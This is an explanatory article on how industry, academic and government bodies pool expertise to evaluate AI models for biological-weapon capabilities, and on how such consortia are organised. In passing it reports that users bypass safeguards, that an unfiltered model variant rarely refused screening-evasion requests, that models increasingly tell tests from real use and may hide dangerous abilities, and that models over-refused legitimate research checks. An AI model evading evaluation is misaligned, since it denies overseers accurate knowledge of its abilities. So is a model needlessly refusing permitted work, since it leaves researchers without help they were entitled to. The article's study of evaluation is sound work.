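# Consortia for AI safety evaluation: how industry, academia and government pool expertise on dangerous capabilities

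## Dangerous capabilities and how they are tested

Consortia for AI safety evaluation are standing bodies in which companies, universities, non-profit organisations and public agencies work together to find out whether AI could help people cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons. Members cooperate under agreed terms but remain separate organisations. They mostly study general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that train the most capable of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A smaller part of the work covers biological AI models, which researchers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences and use to predict or design biological molecules.

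A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help cause large-scale harm. In biology, nearly every such capability also has a good use. For example, a model that can work out why a virus culture died is valuable to a vaccine laboratory. Biologists call research with both kinds of use dual-use, and have argued over it for decades. Drawing on that experience, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that testers should start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. They also argue that testers should describe capabilities by what they make possible, such as raising a pathogen's transmissibility, instead of working from a list of named pathogens. A list gives regulators a clear rule, but biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and nobody can list the results in advance.

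How much a capability matters depends on who would use it. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which step is hardest for them. For example, someone with an undergraduate science background who wants to produce a well-studied virus has to understand the published methods, obtain controlled materials, find a laboratory, and keep living cells free of contamination for weeks. An AI model that explains scientific papers helps this person understand the methods but not obtain the materials. A well-funded team of trained virologists trying to make something new already has the laboratory and the practical skills, but is short of rare scientific judgement.

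Developers build their danger thresholds on contrasts like this one. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with a new model) uses two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the scarce experts needed to make a novel one. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI applied this level as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met it. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or brings novices within reach of a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the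 evidence that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Two competent teams can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model if they have different attackers in mind.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through better instructions, repeated attempts or added software tools. An information hazard is the risk that sharing true information will help someone do harm. Biological testing carries this risk throughout, because a full account of what a model got right may itself serve as a guide. For its GPT-6.2 Astra model, OpenAI invited two specialists in pandemic science to search for dangerous ideas in a secure setting. It published their overall verdict but withheld the details (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

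### Three kinds of test

In a capability evaluation, testers measure how well a model, or a system built around it, performs specified tasks. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, while in others the model writes code or runs biological software. Testers also do red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model freely for harmful abilities. A good result is firm evidence that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but much weaker evidence that a person with access to the model could carry out the real-world activity the task represents.

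Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates both question difficulty and test-taker ability. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on hard tasks that theory links to real-world risk. For the hardest tasks, there may be no standard for judging results. When the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know what result would be worrying, according to Turner.

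A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other controls prevent harmful help in a given configuration. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the non-profit SecureBio, describes testers doing both kinds of work at once. SecureBio examined several variants of the model with different protections. One early variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full protections had refused all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness beneath the filters.

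Such a result holds for one configuration. It gives no assurance about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove many of their safeguards. Refusing everything is not a solution either, because it blocks legitimate work. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that when he used AI agents to fact-check his own review of biosecurity testing, he met refusals from nearly every model he tried and went back to proofreading by hand. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, grades biological requests by risk and ties the grades to recommendations about who should have access, to make models both safer and more useful to scientists.

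An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI access. Researchers usually give everyone the internet, assign AI to half of the participants at random, and compare success rates. If 30% succeed with AI and 20% without, the uplift is a factor of 1.5. This comes closer to measuring what worries governments, because it includes the person using the AI and the mistakes they make. The uplift depends heavily on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a set of computer-based biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory and found no significant difference. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core steps of a virus-making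 workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people succeeded in either group that the data are compatible both with AI lowering the success rate and with AI more than doubling it.

### From a score to a risk

Biological risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and no test measures either. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, and even a study of AI help with weapons work could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers rely on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Researchers also tend to test one tool at a time, although an attacker might combine several. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that general-purpose AI agents can already manage the first steps of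 using specialised biological models, which could make those models usable by people without the training to run them. None of these experiments measures how many people would attempt an attack.

A hypothetical example shows how a high score can mislead. Suppose an attacker must succeed at planning and then at laboratory work. With the internet alone, the attacker would succeed at planning nine times in ten and at laboratory work one time in fifty, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%. A model that guarantees successful planning raises that chance to 2%. A model that adds nothing to the planning, but coaches the attacker well enough to succeed in the laboratory one time in ten, raises it to 9%. A written test of planning would rank the first model higher, even though the second helps the attacker more. If the attacker cannot get the materials, the chance is zero with either model.

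This hands-on skill is part of what biologists call tacit knowledge, ability that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Hong and colleagues chose their models for strong scores on biology benchmarks, but participants in both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial did not test how hard it is to obtain either.

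How much protection the skill barrier gives is disputed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. It argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only the routine techniques. Its evidence is largely that many students and amateurs learn them, which does not show that they could finish a long project unaided. The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells, although the researchers had expected most of them to fail, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

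The participants' lack of manual skill only partly explains the trial's result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on steps that required no laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

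Low scores are also ambiguous, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups used scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) to draw greater hacking ability from some models than testing before release had shown. They also note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In an uplift study, the participants have to draw out the model's abilities themselves, and they may do this badly. Two in five of the AI users in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so low effort is at most part of the explanation. A failed test shows only that a model did not do the task with the help it had, so a reader needs to know how much help that was to interpret the result.

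### Who holds the knowledge

Judging these results well requires knowing the model, the laboratory and the likely attacker, and no single party knows all three.

Developers hold the models, including variants without safeguards, and outsiders can study these only if the company lets them. When outsiders get access before the public does, testers call it pre-release access. Developers also hold the records of how people use their products. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found in the use of Claude; nobody outside the company could have searched for them. Most frontier developers keep their biosecurity evaluations proprietary, according to *BioTIER*, so other scientists cannot fully check the methods.

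Biologists know where experiments usually go wrong and can tell a workable protocol from one that only reads well. They also have long experience deciding which results are too dangerous to publish. But their expectations still need testing. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI-assisted novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues would complete the core steps, about five times the share who did.

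Governments hold classified knowledge of threats, particularly of what other states are doing, and can run tests without publishing the results. Pannu and colleagues report that in October 2024 a US national security memorandum directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could add to deliberate biological threats. But governments do not train the leading models, and an agency that knows which step is hardest for a given group may be unable to share this with the company whose model it is testing.

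Academics and non-profit groups supply much of the method, from randomised trials to benchmark statistics, and they have no product to launch. But they are only partly independent of developers, because they rely on them for access to models. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Reviewers without such access can only use what a company chooses to publish.

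Current models give all these parties reason to hurry. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. It wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The two pandemic specialists, however, found GPT-6.2 Astra poor at inventing new threats.

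Developers, biologists, governments and outside testers can each only partly answer how much such models add to the danger. What do they gain by working together, and what do they still lack?

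## What makes a body a consortium

What the parties gain depends on the terms on which they work together, and people use the word consortium for very different terms. In AI safety evaluation it covers clubs of companies, groups of contractors and panels of scientists. A body is a consortium in the strict sense if it meets four conditions:

1. Its members are separate organisations, which keep their own staff, budgets and decisions.
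2. They work under a standing arrangement, which carries on from one task to the next.
3. More than one of them puts in something the work uses, such as staff time, access to a model, data, laboratory space or money.
4. Together they produce technical work, such as a test, a threat model or a set of findings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium that meets all four. Organisations join it by signing a research agreement. But no law restricts use of the word, so a body's name is little evidence that it is a consortium. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit, counts individual scientists and engineers among its members. EBRC calls itself a public-private partnership in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a reply to questions from NIST. Members of its security working group helped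 to write the reply, much as an expert panel would.

### Neighbouring kinds of body

Like a consortium, a trade association has separate organisations as members, a permanent office and an income from fees. The difference is that a trade association mainly makes an industry's case to lawmakers and the public.

In a two-party testing agreement, a developer lets one outside group examine a model, as when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. Renewing such an agreement for years would not make the two parties a consortium, because their output should not be joint: the tester's verdict is useful only if the developer did not help write it.

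A standards body writes specifications that others are expected to follow, while a consortium can supply the research behind those specifications without deciding what they will be. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its rules would cover how companies test models before launch and report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. How the new body would enforce its standards is still open.

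The members of an expert group are chosen for their knowledge and do not commit their employers to anything. A regulator has legal powers that it can use on a company without the company's consent.

### A club of companies

The Frontier Model Forum resembles a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce.

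Most of what the Frontier Model Forum publishes is technical. Its *Publications* page lists a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations from December 2024, a scheme of reporting tiers for these evaluations from March 2025, and a brief on AI agents that use biological tools from July 2026. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but it answers official requests for comment, including one on the US government's AI Action Plan, and lists testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Technical advice is hard to separate from advocacy here, since any resulting rules would apply to the same companies. Still, the Forum is a consortium, because it is enough that several firms fund and contribute to shared methods over many years.

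The Frontier Model Forum has narrow membership criteria. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, support research by outsiders, and commit to at least three years of funding. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company some way behind the leaders can therefore qualify, but a university biology department or a non-profit tester cannot.

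Outsiders take part in other ways, but without a vote. One of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates is to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information, and its AI Safety Fund gives grants to researchers. At its launch, the Forum promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months. In an earlier version of *Our mission*, it still promised an advisory board, by then a global one. The current version describes only an executive director and the board of company representatives. The Forum can thus pool what developers know, while biologists and officials contribute when the companies ask them to.

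### A consortium with a client

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, put out a tender for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, won the contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling, and three subcontractors. GovAI, a research organisation, works on threat models, Nemesys Insights provides CBRN expertise, and Equistamp builds evaluations.

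SecureBio's announcement calls all six organisations members of the consortium. Partners in a joint bid normally answer to the client, while a subcontractor answers to the partner that hired it. Whether or not subcontractors are counted as members, several separate organisations contribute.

The contract runs for three years. FAR.AI and its partners first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how AI could contribute to a CBRN attack and what level of capability should cause alarm. The group uses these threat models and thresholds to choose tests. It fits existing tests into the scheme, develops new ones and standardises how to report the results. It also does red-teaming and regularly briefs the Commission on new models, incidents and ways of eliciting dangerous abilities.

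Much of this work is routine measurement, as SecureBio's share shows. SecureBio will contribute its existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats those tests miss. It will also have human experts attempt the tasks, so that models' scores can be compared with theirs, and build the software for running biological evaluations consistently across models.

As the client, the European Commission decides what its contractors build, and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires them to develop some evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions, but it also means that other scientists cannot check the tests. Five of the tender's six lots each cover a type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth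 is for software to test AI agents. The six lots are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

The FAR.AI group meets the four conditions, but it exists under a contract. It lasts only as long as its client, the AI Office, pays, and the client sets its questions. The AI Office takes part in the workshops and receives the results, but it is not a member. Only the Commission can use the AI Act's powers over developers, so contractors who find a dangerous capability can report it but cannot order anyone to act.

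No frontier developer belongs to the group, which frees the work from the companies' control but leaves out the people who know most about how the models were built. A consortium does not have to be non-profit either. In November 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the AI Office had set up a similar group for cyber risk. Its members are two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Capgemini will model the risks, build evaluation tools and assess systems on demand.

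The same specialists work with several bodies. FAR.AI also works with the NIST consortium and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has red-teamed GPT-5, according to its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, before the European one. Methods and mistakes can both spread quickly this way, and when two bodies reach the same conclusion, the same people may have done the work for both.

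### People instead of organisations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, convenes a group that is easy to mistake for a consortium. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, the group includes more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts and first met in 2024. The group aims to build a shared understanding of AI-related biological risks, develop and spread protective tools and practices, and persuade governments to adopt rules.

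The published member list includes people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, the vaccine funder CEPI and the research institute RAND. Others work in China, India, Nigeria, Jordan and Singapore. The members come from more countries than those of the Frontier Model Forum or the FAR.AI group, which is a strength when the danger crosses borders.

Two working groups do the technical work. One studies biological design tools, which are AI models that help design molecules or organisms. The other covers horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. They pass their drafts to the full Forum for discussion, which gives the results the authority of an international group. In 2025, more than 35 experts issued a statement, developed through the Forum, urging governments, industry, scientists and funders to act. A scan of the field from spring 2026 found that protein design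 was progressing steadily and that coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter.

The AIxBio Global Forum is a standing body whose members produce work together, but those members are individuals, not organisations. If the member from Google DeepMind supports a recommendation, that does not commit the company to follow it or to supply a model for testing. This makes it easier to bring together people whose employers compete or whose governments distrust each other, but it also limits the Forum to judgement and advice. To become a consortium, it would need its members' employers to join and commit staff, data or models under agreed terms.

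### A laboratory with corporate donors

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is the hardest case. The government announced it on 24 October 2026 as an independent non-profit organisation, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from two companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out what each company has offered:

- OpenAI will give £100 million in compute (time on powerful computers) and model credits (prepaid use of its models). It will also give access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
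- Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, model access and dedicated technical support.
- Google DeepMind, which has announced no sum, will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialised science models.
- Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will give access to those models and technical help.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' £200 million is not cash. In its announcement, the government named no director, site or start date, and gave no period for spending its own £100 million.

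The Lab's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Neither involves testing whether a model is dangerous. The Lab's wider mission includes research on biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so it could take up testing later. For now, Britain's AI Security Institute does that testing, and the same spending package includes £120 million for the Institute.

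Several parties contribute to the Lab, but it will have its own staff and do much of the work itself, which makes it a research institute with partners. The National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which the Lab is a part, comes closer to a consortium. The government's Initiative also brings in the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and life-science companies. If these organisations regularly do research together, the Initiative will meet all four conditions, though as a consortium for biological defence rather than AI evaluation.

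| Body | Type | Who may join | Who pays | What the parties contribute | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Consortium within one industry | Companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale | Member firms, through fees | Money, technical and operational expertise | Briefs and reports on methods, shared information, research grants |
| FAR.AI-led group | Consortium by contract | Organisations in the winning bid | European Commission | Threat models, tests, red-teaming | Risk models, private and public tests, assessments for the AI Office |
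| Capgemini-led group | Consortium by contract | Organisations the AI Office selected | European Commission | Risk modelling, testing and compliance expertise | Cyber evaluation tools and assessments |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Expert group | Individual experts and industry leaders | NTI convenes it; its page names no funder | Time and judgement | Statements, recommendations, scans of the field |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Research institute with partners | Partners by arrangement with the Lab | British government, with company gifts in kind | Public money, compute, credits, model access, support | Detection methods and medical countermeasures (planned) |

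### What gifts in kind do

Up to two-thirds of the Lab's announced £300 million will come as goods and services from companies whose technology is part of the reason for having the Lab. Stan reports that Nvidia made a similar pledge earlier in October, of $250 million in computing power for AI safety research in Britain.

The sums are hard to interpret because the giver sets the price of what it gives. The headline figure therefore doesn't show what the gift costs the company or how much research the Lab can do with it. Suppose a company charges £1 for model use that costs it 40p to provide. A gift of £100 million in credits then costs the company £40 million. If it later halves its prices, the same credits buy twice as much model use.

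Credits also tie the Lab to the donor. Cash could pay for a technician, a sequencing machine or a rival's model, but Claude credits can be spent only on Claude. Scientists who build their methods around free models will find it hard to switch if a better one appears elsewhere or the donor stops giving. They may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a company whose goodwill they need. This could happen without anyone making a threat, but the Lab is too new to show whether it will.

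How much it matters who the donor is depends on the work. Animal tests can show whether a vaccine candidate prevents infection, regardless of who supplied the model that helped design it. Policy advice is harder to check. The Lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. AI companies are investing heavily in the life sciences, according to the AIxBio Global Forum's spring scan, so a donor could easily have a commercial interest in the Lab's advice.

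Testing a donor's own model would be the most difficult. The AI Office expects outside evaluators to be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). This expectation applies to evaluators under the AI Act and does not bind a British research laboratory. By the same standard, however, a Lab with up to £100 million in gifts from OpenAI or Anthropic would be a poor choice to decide whether that company's model was safe to release.

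There is nevertheless a good case for accepting the gifts, because refusing them would give the Lab less independence than it might seem. A biosecurity laboratory using the ordinary versions of the leading models would constantly run into refusals. It needs trusted access, which lets vetted users work with capabilities that a company withholds from the public, and only the companies can grant it. If the government paid for every credit in cash, the Lab would owe the companies no money, but it would still depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for permission to use the models.

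The gifts also leave public money for things that credits cannot buy. Public budgets in this field can be small. The EU's six-lot tender, for example, is worth less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone has pledged to the Lab. Because several companies give, none of them can stop the work by leaving, provided that the Lab's methods can run on more than one company's models.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers' biological evaluations have largely examined the standard public product and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. The Lab may therefore work with model versions that are more helpful than the public ones and whose dangers developers have studied less, so it will have to control carefully who uses them and for what.

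On balance, the British government is right to accept the gifts for detection and medical countermeasures, as long as others evaluate the donors' models. It could limit its dependence on the donors by publishing how long each company's commitment lasts, whether the company may see or delay findings before publication, and whether the Lab may freely compare the company's models with a competitor's. EBRC recommended something similar for evaluations in 2024, arguing that conflicts of interest are common and that outside evaluators should follow defined processes with measures to keep them impartial. The government has promised the Lab a scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and the third sector, but has not yet said whether the donors' employees may sit on it.

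## Open membership: the NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium has about 290 members, more than any other body in this field. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidelines but cannot fine an AI company or stop a product. It therefore depends on willing contributors, and almost any organisation with relevant expertise may apply to join, whereas the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies at or near the frontier.

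### From 2023 to 2026

NIST called for members on 2 November 2023, a day after the US government announced its AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. President Biden had just signed an executive order that gave NIST a long list of tasks, including guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. NIST expected to rely heavily on industry and other interested groups to carry out these tasks (NIST, 2023).

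By mid-January 2024, more than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The government launched the consortium under that name on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST's first member list (2024) included Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America, American University's business school and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Membership passed 280 by June, and members first met in person in early December, at the University of Maryland.

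Little public news followed for almost 18 months. Applications had closed in January 2024 and were still closed in June 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium, widened its scope to include AI innovation and adoption, and invited new members. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, about 20 months after the Maryland meeting.

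### How an organisation joins

1. The organisation sends a letter of interest. It describes the role it wants, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical resources it would use. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST does not treat it as confidential.
2. NIST screens the applicant and selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It accepts letters at any time and reviews them about twice a year. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not.
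3. The organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with outsiders. NIST may offer a different agreement to a body that cannot legally sign a CRADA.
4. Its staff join the consortium's work. Members may contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for meetings.

NIST selects members in order of application, so it does not have to rank a trade union against a software company. The mix of members therefore depends partly on who applies early, and a consortium that needed ten virologists could not be sure of getting them this way. NIST also does not promise to use what a member offers.

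When the consortium launched, VentureBeat reported that membership cost $1,000 a year. At that rate, 290 members would bring in $290,000, enough to employ perhaps two scientists, so most of the consortium's resources have to come from members' own staff and equipment. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the AI Safety Institute itself was an "unfunded mandate". NIST does not mention a fee in its joining instructions of October 2026.

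### What the CRADA requires

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the original call for members, cites the federal statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) as part of its legal authority. Under that statute, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but may not give its partners money. The partners may contribute money as well as these other resources. A small university group therefore has to find its own funding for the time it spends on the consortium.

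Members must name everyone who will take part, including people who help only briefly or informally. NIST expects members to collaborate with its staff and the other participants. A frontier developer could meet these terms by sending a specialist to meetings. NIST's public description of the consortium does not require a developer to supply an unreleased model, publish its test results or follow a task group's advice.

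The 2026 version of the agreement also restricts what members say in public. A member may describe its role only in a set paragraph, which states that NIST does not endorse any product. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST's public affairs office must clear opinion articles before publication. These rules stop companies from advertising membership as a government seal of approval. They also make it harder for a dissatisfied member to say publicly that a task group is achieving nothing.

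NIST refers members to the agreement for intellectual property terms, and gives the template to qualifying applicants. Under the statute's general terms, a partner may keep the rights to an invention made solely by its own employees, and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. The laboratory may license or assign its own employees' inventions to the partner.

The statute also forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a partner supplies. For up to five years, the laboratory may withhold results of the joint work that would have been protected in this way if the partner had supplied them. These rules bind the government, while the agreement determines what members may do with each other's information. The statutory rules protect commercial secrets, but a finding can be dangerous without having any commercial value. Members who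 want to discuss how a model helped to make a virus more transmissible therefore need further rules on who may hear that information.

### Task groups and zero drafts

In 2024 the consortium had five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (such as AI-made images), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST (2024) tied them directly to Biden's executive order. In its announcement of May 2026, NIST lists six task groups:

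- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV):** drafts standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- **Annotation for AI risks and validity:** supports a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's own evaluation programme, ARIA.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods:** identifies the most important gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
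- **BENGAL:** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models.
- **Documentation cards:** writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** shares methods of measurement and evaluation relevant to chemical and biological security.

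The TEVV group is to produce what NIST calls a zero draft, an early version of a technical standard that interested parties help to write before a private standards body takes it up. Standards bodies' committees usually write their own first drafts, and an organisation that cannot send experts to years of meetings has little influence on the text. In NIST's pilot project, officials publish an outline, collect public comments, and then release and revise a full draft. They submit the result to a standards body, which follows its own procedures and can change the text. NIST hopes this process will produce standards faster and give more people a say in them.

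By March 2026, NIST had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on TEVV and one on documenting datasets and models, according to slides by NIST (2026). Full drafts were the next step. Neither subject is specific to biology, but the standards could still help biosecurity testers. For example, a documentation standard could require every test report to state which version of a model the testers used, which safeguards were on and how much elicitation they tried. However, a standard that has to suit both chatbots and medical scanners cannot cover virology in much detail, so a specialist group would need to do that work.

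### The chemical and biological group

NIST has published very little about its specialist group. At the Maryland meeting in December 2024, members presented work on evaluating whether general-purpose models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* mentions "key takeaways" on capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methodology, but does not give them. The group appears never to have published its own report.

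The three areas were well chosen, but an outside scientist cannot learn from the published summary which threat models the members preferred or what they thought was wrong with existing tests.

Much more expert advice to NIST on this subject became public through the AI Safety Institute's open request for information, in October 2024, on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. EBRC was one of the organisations that replied. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) asked the Institute to establish a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information. The consortium already brought such people together, so the proposal suggests that the Center's researchers did not think it was filling this need.

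They also recommended a standard set of tests for biological AI models, and their example is work an open group could do well. The developers of ESM3, a model that works with protein sequences and structures, had compared two versions of it, one of them trained without data on potentially dangerous viral proteins. Removing the data made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but did not unduly harm its predictions for other proteins. ProteinGym, a public collection, already has 217 sets of laboratory measurements for checking such predictions. Hundreds of organisations could therefore help turn this comparison into a standard test without revealing anything new.

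Other tests, such as those for whether a model can design a virus that escapes human immunity, would be far riskier to share, so the Johns Hopkins researchers recommended developing cybersecurity protections alongside the tests.

NIST restarted the group in 2026 so that members could share new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field. The aim is modest, since the chemical and biological group has no stated product, while the TEVV group has to produce a draft standard and the documentation group a set of templates. Sharing methods can still save effort, for example if a laboratory tells others that a popular question set contains wrong answers. The consortium's work is not due to resume until August 2026, so it is too early to judge the new group by its results. NIST could make those results easier to judge by asking for a public document, such as a guide to testing biological models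 with harmless data.

### Is open membership worth it?

Open membership could bring NIST broader knowledge, public legitimacy and wide use of its methods. Wide use matters most because NIST cannot compel anyone to adopt its methods, and organisations are more likely to adopt a method they helped to develop. Hospitals and state governments can add to what developers know about building models, because they see what happens when ordinary staff rely on them. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* includes statements from the Cleveland Clinic, California's technology department and the oil company BP, as well as from the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. People who distrust tests that AI companies write for themselves have some reason to put more trust in such a mixed group.

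The main argument against openness is that members cannot safely share sensitive findings. Suppose each organisation that learns of a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 290, it is about 95%. Telling only one task group would not solve the problem. If the members were spread evenly over six groups, each would have about 48 organisations, and the chance of a leak would still be about 38%.

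NIST handles the most sensitive work outside the consortium. CAISI tests unreleased models under separate agreements with developers, and officials from several agencies study national security risks in a government-only taskforce called TRAINS. The March 2026 slides also list METR and Carnegie Mellon University among the groups with individual agreements that can give CAISI access to private benchmarks. Both were already consortium members, so membership alone was evidently not enough for this work. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to have a closed body alongside the open one, but not to abolish the open one.

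Open membership can also dilute effort, because members' interests differ widely. Backpack Healthcare, which treats children's mental health, joined to share its experience in that field, and the design company Canva wrote about giving its customers confidence in AI. These aims are reasonable but have little to do with pandemics. Every extra subject takes time from the few NIST staff who run the groups.

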